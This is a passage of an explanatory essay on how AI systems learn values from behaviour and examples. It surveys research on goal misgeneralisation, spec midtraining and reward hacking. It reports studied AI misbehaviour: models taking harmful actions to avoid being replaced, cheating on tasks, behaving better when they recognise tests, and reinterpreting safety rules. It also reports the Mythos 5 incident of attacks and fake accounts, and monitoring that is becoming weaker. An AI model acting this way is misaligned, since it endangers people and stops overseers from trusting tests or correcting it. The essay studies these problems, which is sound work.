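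The share of coins an agent collects can hide this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would get the coin merely in passing, got it in 55.5%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters rather than from having partly learned the goal.

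Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the real goal or provide more frequent feedback. In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening chests. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents still tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests. An assistant that kept booking overtime after the parent's pay rise would be making a similar mistake.

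In a third game, the reward during training was a yellow line. At test time, the agent could choose either a yellow gem or a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether the goal was yellow things or lines, so its choice must have come from the network's tendency to favour colour over shape.

Varying the training levels helps. When just 2% of them had randomly placed coins, the agent reached the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But these designers knew the goal was the coin and could see that it was always on the right. Someone collecting examples of honesty can't list everything that happens to accompany honesty in those examples, so they can't vary all of it.

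### Two explanations for the same cheeses

Developers first train a language model to predict a large collection of text (*pretraining*), then fine-tune it on conversations. Some also write a *model spec*, or constitution, that describes how the model should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on AI-written documents that discuss the spec.

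Li and colleagues demonstrated the idea with conversations in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordability, favour American culture, or just like those cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on the same conversations.

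The copies generalised differently. The one trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible things in areas the examples never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The one trained on the pro-American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents discuss the values openly, so they alone could have produced this result. To check, Li and colleagues trained more copies on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese conversations. These copies showed the intended values less than those also trained on the conversations, so the conversations contributed too.

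A calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how the two could work together. Suppose the model starts with four possible ways to respond to questions about what it likes:

| Training | Favours affordable things | Favours American things | Just likes these cheeses | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Examples only | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Affordability documents only | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
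| Documents, then examples | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0% |

The examples rule out the last column but can't distinguish between the other three. The documents supply an assumption that the examples can't, which makes affordability more likely, but it is still quite possible that the model has no preference at all. Li and colleagues found the same pattern, although real training doesn't work through a list of hypotheses like this. Similarly, the parent's evenings alone couldn't show whether she was motivated by her family's security or her career.

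The model's values therefore depend on the explanation being right. The same cheese conversations fit either spec, so if the developers had misunderstood why people preferred cream cheese, the examples would not have revealed the mistake.

### From cheese to misconduct

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model working as an office agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means. The researchers wrote a spec explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a system with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning examples were conversations with one question and one answer, and looked nothing like the tests.

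They compared the method with fine-tuning on examples that included written-out reasoning, but without the documents. These are the shares of test runs in which the models acted harmfully:

| Model | Starting rate | Examples with reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on both the documents and the examples worked much better than training on either alone. Models trained on the documents and on examples without written-out reasoning also did better than models trained on examples with reasoning but not on the documents.

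The advantage depends on how many examples the developers have. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same result, and Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer when the examples included reasoning. But with the largest numbers of examples, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

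Another experiment used the method to study what a spec should contain. It compared three specs based on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into many detailed ones and was about as long as the second. Both the explanations and the detailed rules reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone.

The biggest reported difference was in how often the models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. That makes sense, because it is harder to reinterpret a rule whose purpose is clear. But detailed rules also helped, so some of the benefit of explanations may come from giving the model more information about what its developers want.

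### Good conduct with good reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the training examples themselves. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, made by the AI company Anthropic, and used tests that offer a model an unethical way to reach a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first tried training the model on situations much like the tests. They generated tens of thousands of these situations, kept only the responses that showed good behaviour, and trained the model on about 10,000 of those responses. Although every example showed the model turning down the same sort of opportunity for misconduct as in the tests, misconduct fell only to 15%.

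For the next set, they added instructions when generating the responses, for example to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules. They then removed the instructions and trained the model only on the better responses. The conduct in these examples was as good as before, but the responses discussed the ethics of the situation in more depth. The best version of the instructions reduced misconduct to about 3%. Results were similar when every set had exactly 8,000 examples, so set size doesn't explain the difference.

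A third set looked much less like the tests. In its conversations, a user who could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight asks the model for advice. The model gives a thoughtful answer but takes no action itself. This set had 3 million *tokens* (pieces of text), yet it reduced misconduct to about 1%, as much as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger.

Models trained on the advice conversations also did better on a broader assessment of many other kinds of bad behaviour. Training on examples similar to the tests reduced misconduct in those tests but did little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues mention that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such examples. It almost never misbehaved in the test they resembled, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than some later Claude models. Like the agent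 that ran to the right, it seems to have learned something that worked in situations close to its training but not far beyond them.

To find out why the advice set worked, Kutasov and colleagues removed steps from the process that produced it, a method called *ablation*:

| How they made the advice set | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| Full process | About 1% |
| Without rewriting the users' questions | 2% |
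| Without rewriting the model's answers | 19% |

In the rewriting step, another copy of Claude reads the conversation and the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, then revises the answer to fit that part as closely as possible. Without this step, training on the advice set was hardly better than no training.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations their safety training didn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. They therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one test, misconduct fell from 65% to 19%, though few of the documents were related to the test. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

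But the models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". They had learned which values Claude is supposed to have more fully than they had adopted those values. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later released model.

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that values added after pretraining are a superficial layer that users can easily get around, and that developers should build values into all the training text from the beginning. For example, instead of an encyclopedia entry on forestry, a model might train on a conversation in which a kind grandfather explains how to look after a forest. The results with stories and documents make this approach more plausible, but the paper reports no experiments. Existing AI models would also have to rewrite an enormous amount of text, which would then reflect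 their own values.

### What changed along with the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model must learn why good behaviour makes sense, and that demonstrating the behaviour is not enough. A plausible explanation is that an example showing only a refusal fits many rules, such as refusing anything that mentions a rival. If the example also includes the reason, that the action would deceive the company's owners, fewer rules fit because the model has to predict the reason too.

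However, the experiments changed several things at once. Rewriting an answer to fit the constitution could improve its advice, tone and attention to detail as well as its reasons. The increase from 1% to 19% shows that the rewriting had an effect, but not which part of it was responsible. The added instructions have the same problem, because they covered honesty and respect for human decisions as well as careful thinking. A cleaner experiment would keep the improved advice and either delete the explanations or replace them with equally long ones unrelated to the choice.

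The cheese experiment is better controlled because it kept the examples the same and varied only the explanations. It is good evidence that explanations can determine which value a model learns. But it used a small model and harmless preferences, and the explanations came in separate documents.

The results with 80,000 examples suggest that enough written-out reasoning in the examples can replace the documents, at least in a test this easy. They don't show that a model can do without reasons, because the examples that caught up were the ones that included reasoning.

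The two studies are also not independent, since both come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme and share several authors. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work and that other developers may get different results. On present evidence, developers have good reason to include explanations but little basis for predicting how much they will help with a different model or value.

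### Side effects of training one value

Even if examples teach the intended value, they may also teach others. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open models to express one of 15 traits at a time. Some traits were desirable, such as honesty and empathy, but they also included undesirable ones, such as deception, to study the effects on safety. They call these traits values, but define them by how a response reads, which is a weaker standard than the one used for a person's values.

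The examples came from existing collections in which people or AI models had picked the better of two responses. An AI model found the pairs where only one response expressed the trait. People who checked samples agreed that the trait was there in 77% of cases on average, but only 38% for empathy, perhaps because nearly all chatbot responses sound empathetic and people no longer notice it.

Models trained on one trait also expressed related ones, such as innovation after training on creativity and fairness after training on justice. Whatever the trait, the models became more validating, meaning more inclined to affirm the user's feelings and views. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made them refuse more harmful requests, while training for violence or deception made them refuse fewer. Surprisingly, training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for violence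 or deception.

These side effects don't all come from the examples. Arora and colleagues measured them in models that were both trained on examples of a trait and instructed to express it. In one model that was already a trained assistant, the chosen trait appeared in 2.8% of responses at first, 4.5% after training on examples, 43% with the instruction alone, and 49% with both. For models like this, the instruction probably caused much of the change.

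Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked whether developers could predict side effects before training. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four open models on each of 49 of them. They then gave every copy situations in which two values conflict, and measured how far training on one value had shifted the model's choices on the others. Suppose a model sides with privacy in 60% of conflicts before it trains on honesty and in 80% afterwards. Training has then closed half of the remaining gap, so the score is

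(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

The obvious method, comparing descriptions of the values, barely predicted these scores, with a correlation of 0.05. It assumes that values with similar meanings will change together. Comparing records of a model's internal activity while it applied each value in particular situations worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation for a method of this kind was about 0.89.

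A developer therefore can't tell from the word "family" how training a model to value families would affect its attitude to safety. Theories of human values may not help much either. Liu and colleagues grouped values by a model's internal activity, and these groups matched the effects of training better than categories based on theories such as Schwartz's did.

The researchers also trained models on sets of six values. When the values in a set were similar, as measured by the model's internal activity, the model was more likely to stick to them after the researchers inserted into the conversation a response that violated them. Similarity between the descriptions of the values did not reliably predict this. So it may be easier to teach a model a set of values that it already represents in similar ways, though people don't necessarily choose their values for how well they go together.

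### Judging a model's values from tests

All these studies judge what a model has learned from its behaviour in tests, which is another case of inferring values from behaviour. If a model has learned to avoid harm only in tests, then in every test it recognises it will behave just like a model that has learned to avoid harm in general. Recognising a test is then like the coin being on the right, because it accompanies good behaviour in every case the developers observe.

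Models are now good at recognising tests. In work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Opus 4.6 mentioned recognising a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

This makes a good result much less informative. Suppose the developers think it equally likely that a model has learned to avoid harm or only to avoid it in tests, and that a model of the second kind would misbehave in half of the tests it fails to recognise. After ten tests without misconduct, their confidence that it has learned to avoid harm should be:

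| Share of tests the model recognises | Confidence after ten good results |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 100% | 50% |

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so researchers have started to measure how much recognising a test changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they could cheat, with and without a line saying that the task measured their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. These figures come from one task in a study that took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

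Anthropic's own tests of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, support the same conclusion. An automated review of the model's internal activity found that in 43% of conversations, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

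In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Models may therefore be responding to what they think the test measures, and they sometimes guess wrong.

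Experts with access to the same models can disagree about why a model behaves well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in repeated tests after a security incident. Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is because the newer models were trained better or because they were more aware of being tested.

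Developers can also read a model's written reasoning as it works, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Written reasons can also be wrong, and a model may not act on the reasons it can state. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the model from that incident, which had tried to attack real people outside its test. In simulated versions of the situation, it often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

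Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weaker evidence, because a model that had learned only to behave well in tests would do the same.

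## Using a learned value beyond the observed cases

A system that has learned a value, or a proxy for one, eventually has to apply it to cases that nobody recorded. It may also search through far more options than the people it learned from considered. In either situation, a proxy can lead to different choices from the value it stands for, even if the two matched in every recorded case.

### Values that nobody has acted on

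People care about many more outcomes than their behaviour can reveal, so a system that learns their values has to predict the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx introduces this *value generalisation problem* with the example that most people would rather not have a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have ever shown this by running away from one. A music service can predict what a listener will like from what similar listeners enjoy. A system that can affect much more of the world also needs to know how people would judge events with no precedent, and it has no such statistics for those.

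People manage this all the time. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, since the cousin presumably values staying healthy. The proposal is that AI systems should make the same kind of inference, from one value to another. The value of an outcome o to a person is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is the value the person places on o for its own sake. Each Impact term covers one other outcome x that the person cares about. It is the expected value from x if o happens minus the expected value from x if o doesn't, calculated from the person's own beliefs about the probabilities.

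In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose the flu is worth −100 to her and a sore arm −1, and she believes the vaccine cuts her chance of flu from 10% to 4%. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6, so the vaccination is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0 and the vaccination would be worth −1.

An ordinary IRL system might infer only that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have no basis for predicting that she would welcome some other protection against flu.

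Treating a means as an end can do a lot of damage even when the error is small. Suppose a family holiday is worth 100 to the parent, and she needs 99 days to save for it. If she repeatedly saves up and takes the holiday, she gains an average of 1 a day. Suppose her assistant has wrongly learned that each day with the full amount in the bank is worth 2 in itself. Keeping the money forever then scores 2 a day, so the assistant never lets her book the holiday. She loses the whole holiday because of an error equal to 2% of its value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case with this structure and proves that even slight confusion of this kind can cause severe misalignment.

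### Wrong beliefs and wrong basic values

The formula has to use the person's actual beliefs, even if they are false. Suppose Miriam's brother dreads the flu as much as she does but believes that the vaccine raises his chance of catching it from 10% to 15%. For him the impact is −5 and the vaccination is worth −6, so he refuses it. Like the frightened vaccine refuser described earlier, he would look careless about his health to a system that got his beliefs wrong.

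Someone also has to decide whose beliefs to use. For the smoker in the 1930s, smoking was worth 1 given his own beliefs and −2 given accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of these a system should act on.

Errors in the basic values also carry over to new cases. The parent's calendar couldn't show whether she works late for her career or for her family's security. Suppose an insurer offers a new policy that would replace her salary if she lost her job. The policy is worth a lot to her if she values security, and much less if she only wants the senior post. Because her calendar is ambiguous, the formula's estimate of the policy's worth to her is ambiguous too, although her reaction to the offer would help to resolve this.

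De Font-Reaulx's paper reports no experiments. It makes a good case that human values have enough structure for this kind of inference, but it doesn't show that a system could learn the structure accurately.

### Values about things people can't observe

The smoker's beliefs can be replaced with accurate ones because both sets of beliefs are about smoking and health. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers a harder case, in which someone values the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are.

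The difficulty with ghosts also applies to most of what people value, which they infer instead of observing directly. Wentworth calls these inferred things latent variables in people's model of the world. The parent wants her children to be secure, but she only sees evidence of their security, such as a bank balance. A system that learned to improve the evidence could satisfy her by displaying a false balance.

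Wentworth imagines a system that asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. In some of these worlds a genocide is happening in a remote country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. The person gives low rankings only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, so the system learns that people want genocides to stay out of the news. Asking the person to rank the system's possible actions instead doesn't fix this. People can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions involve things they have no concept of, just as people in premodern times had no concept of genetic engineering.

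Observing more behaviour wouldn't help either. People's choices can't show how much they care about strangers they will never affect, just as the parent's choices can't show whether she loves sunny days.

A system that plans with the person's model of the world therefore repeats the person's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person values. One reply to Wentworth's essay points out that people have often found out that something they valued doesn't exist. It suggests that a system should learn how people would want to handle such discoveries, instead of following a rule that its designers picked. That seems sensible, but it gives the system one more thing to infer from limited evidence.

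The dilemma may not arise for many ordinary things. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs across the world, and Wentworth expects even an alien would recognise it.

### Searching for the highest score

A proxy can also fail in familiar conditions if a system searches hard enough for high scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

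Suppose the parent's assistant generates many possible schedules, scores each one and picks the highest. Each score is the schedule's true value to her plus an independent error. The true value and the error each follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives averages, and its last column includes rare large errors, which I explain below.

| Schedules compared | Score of the chosen schedule | Its true value | True value of the best schedule | True value of the chosen schedule with rare large errors |
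|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

In a simple example, each of 1,000 options has a score equal to its true value plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The highest of 1,000 draws from that distribution averages 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so the option with the highest score has an average true value of half that, or 2.29.

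The chosen schedule is worse than it looks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. But a longer search still helps here, and the parent always gets about 71% of the value that a perfect measure would find. Some errors do no harm. For example, a proxy that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

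Suppose that one schedule in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring, which adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to its score. The fault rarely appears among ten schedules, but among 1,000 there is a 63% chance that at least one has it. A faulty schedule nearly always gets the highest score, though on average it is no better than a schedule picked at random. As the last column shows, searching more schedules improves the result at first, but the improvement eventually disappears.

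*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for *heavy-tailed* errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as the size increases. When extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values, a very high score most likely comes from an extreme error and an ordinary true value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, like the normal errors in the table, harder optimisation can keep raising it.

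Developers often penalise a language model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can't be relied on against heavy-tailed errors. A model could behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally produce an output with an extremely high score. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high without any improvement in true value.

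The two open reward models tested seemed to be light-tailed, which is reassuring, but light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true value. Suppose a proxy scores very good and very bad schedules exactly, and makes large errors only on mediocre ones. Even if those errors average zero, the highest scores will mostly go to mediocre schedules that the proxy overrates.

### Things the proxy leaves out

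Some proxies fail because they omit something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine whose objective covers only part of what a person cares about, in a world with limited resources. Suppose the parent cares equally about income, progress at work, time with her children and sleep, and her total value is the sum of the four amounts. As in one of their examples, the squares of the amounts can add up to no more than 100, so each extra unit of one thing requires giving up more and more of the others. The assistant's objective includes only income and progress at work.

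| Income and progress, each | Children and sleep, each | Assistant's score | Total value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The assistant helps at first because she starts out short of money. By the end, it lowers her total by nearly 2 points to raise its own score by 0.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a machine settles on a final state, everything the objective omits will be at its lowest possible level. They also give conditions under which the person's total eventually falls below any level. Roughly, extreme changes in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted thing must be able to get bad enough. The result depends on the omitted things competing for resources with the included ones, so an assistant that ignored the parent's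 taste in music would probably do her little harm.

### Rising scores and falling accuracy

Researchers have observed these effects in trained models, mostly on tasks where they can check the proxy against a right answer. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers and a separate reward model picks the one it scores highest. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) tested six reward models on maths and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

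With few answers to choose from, the difference in averages matters most, and picking the highest score improves accuracy. With many, the extremes matter most, and wrong answers start to win. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

n = exp(d² / 2s²),

where d is the gap between the averages and s is how much larger the standard deviation is for wrong answers. With d = 1 and s = 0.3, this happens at about 260 answers. With s = 0.4 it takes only 23.

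Training can have the same effect. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's reward, which gave partial credit, held at 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

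Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Researchers in these studies could tell which was happening because they had correct answers, or a second reward model standing in for the truth. Developers who train a model on a proxy for family security have no correct answers to check against, so they might see only the proxy score rising.

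### Staying uncertain and asking

As one remedy, the system can treat what it has learned as evidence instead of as a final objective. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person and a machine as players who both receive the person's reward, which only the person knows. This gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to watch and ask questions.

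A related approach, inverse reward design, applies the same idea to a reward function that engineers have written. The system treats the function as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind. If a robot meets terrain that its designers never considered, the written reward is weak evidence of whether they would want the robot to cross it, so a cautious robot goes around.

Suppose that after the parent's pay rise, her assistant considers "values career" and "values the family's security" equally likely. Planning the right kind of evening is worth 1, planning the wrong kind is worth 0, and interrupting her with a question subtracts 0.1. Guessing is then worth 0.5 on average, while asking is worth 0.9 if she answers accurately. The assistant should therefore ask unless it is more than 90% sure which value she holds.

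This protects her only if the assistant's confidence is justified. When its list contained only "values career" and "values time with family", it was 95% sure after five evenings, so it would never have asked about the mortgage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular correction can work even with incomplete objectives. At each step, the person gives the machine an objective covering the things that matter most to her then. The parent would start with income and add her children when more time with them mattered as much as more money. Each step makes her better off if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and does not interfere with her ability to change its objective. If the machine can also hold everything outside its current objective constant, the process can reach the best possible outcome, but they acknowledge that this is hard when the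 list of things to hold constant is long and unknown.

### Optimising less

Another remedy is to stop before the proxy fails. Yano and colleagues estimate that point from the scores alone and stop generating answers there. With a reward model that often showed the problem, this improved accuracy in the affected cases. Khalaf and colleagues instead favour high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. They tested this with a proxy that was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, it gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a version designed not to get worse as the number of answers grows.

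Improving the proxy helps too. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

Khalaf and colleagues need some examples of the true reward to tune their method. These are easy to get for maths problems, but getting them for someone's values would require a measure of those values, and developers used a proxy because they didn't have one.

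Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that restraint becomes essential as systems become more capable. In their model, a fixed objective that judges only outcomes would need an impractical amount of information about what people want before a very capable system could maximise it safely. A system that acts at random does little harm, because causing a catastrophe requires competence. They also prove that even a proxy containing very little information can do some good if it is optimised weakly enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

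The main theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values are not like this. For example, if we know that someone wants to stay healthy, we can infer that they want to avoid scorpions. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but still treat different groups as unrelated. A system that could reliably infer new values from basic ones might need far less information than they suggest.

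### Having the concept and acting on it

A language model already has some relevant knowledge when it learns about one person. In the 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that training a system to predict may give it a usable concept of human values before anyone tries to teach it one. Some neural networks develop a simple internal signal for "tree" without being given a definition, because the concept compactly summarises information that is useful for prediction. Human values may be a similarly useful summary of people. Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems would learn a simple representation of human values, but has since expressed more confidence about the things people care about than about the values themselves.

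FAR AI's *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) provides some evidence for this part of the argument. It found that language models pick up information about human wellbeing from ordinary text. The researchers got accuracy comparable to the 74.6% of an older model fine-tuned on the full training data, without fine-tuning the language model on the task.

Having human-like concepts also seems to help a system learn values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, simulated learners that repeatedly chose among described actions and received scores based on human judgements. Learners improved faster, took fewer harmful actions along the way and did better on unfamiliar actions when their sense of which actions are similar was closer to people's. If such a learner gets a low score for stealing sweets,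 it can avoid other kinds of theft without trying them. The learners received scores directly, though, so the study didn't test whether they could infer values from behaviour.

A model that has learned the concept of human values still has to act on it. Wentworth suggests that further training on human feedback might achieve this by luck. The feedback is only a proxy for human values, but if it is noisy enough, the model may predict it best by using the concept it already has. The feedback must be good enough to lead the model to that concept, but not so detailed that the model learns to predict the feedback process itself. Wentworth acknowledges that no amount of noise may meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10–20% chance if the model has already learned the concept, and the whole path about 10% in the short term and perhaps 5% in the long term.

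The trained models described so far give reasons for caution about this step. After full training, the legal model was wrong on 141 of 320 test examples that it had answered correctly before, and right on only 4 that it had got wrong. It evidently had abilities that training on the proxy reward led it not to use. Similarly, Claude models learned which values they were supposed to have without fully adopting them.

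Wentworth expects the main failure to come from how developers choose between models. They try many training methods and keep the models that seem to do what people want, which also favours models that only seem to do so. As with the parent's schedules, this is a search for the highest score, but here the options are whole models and the score is how well they appear to behave.
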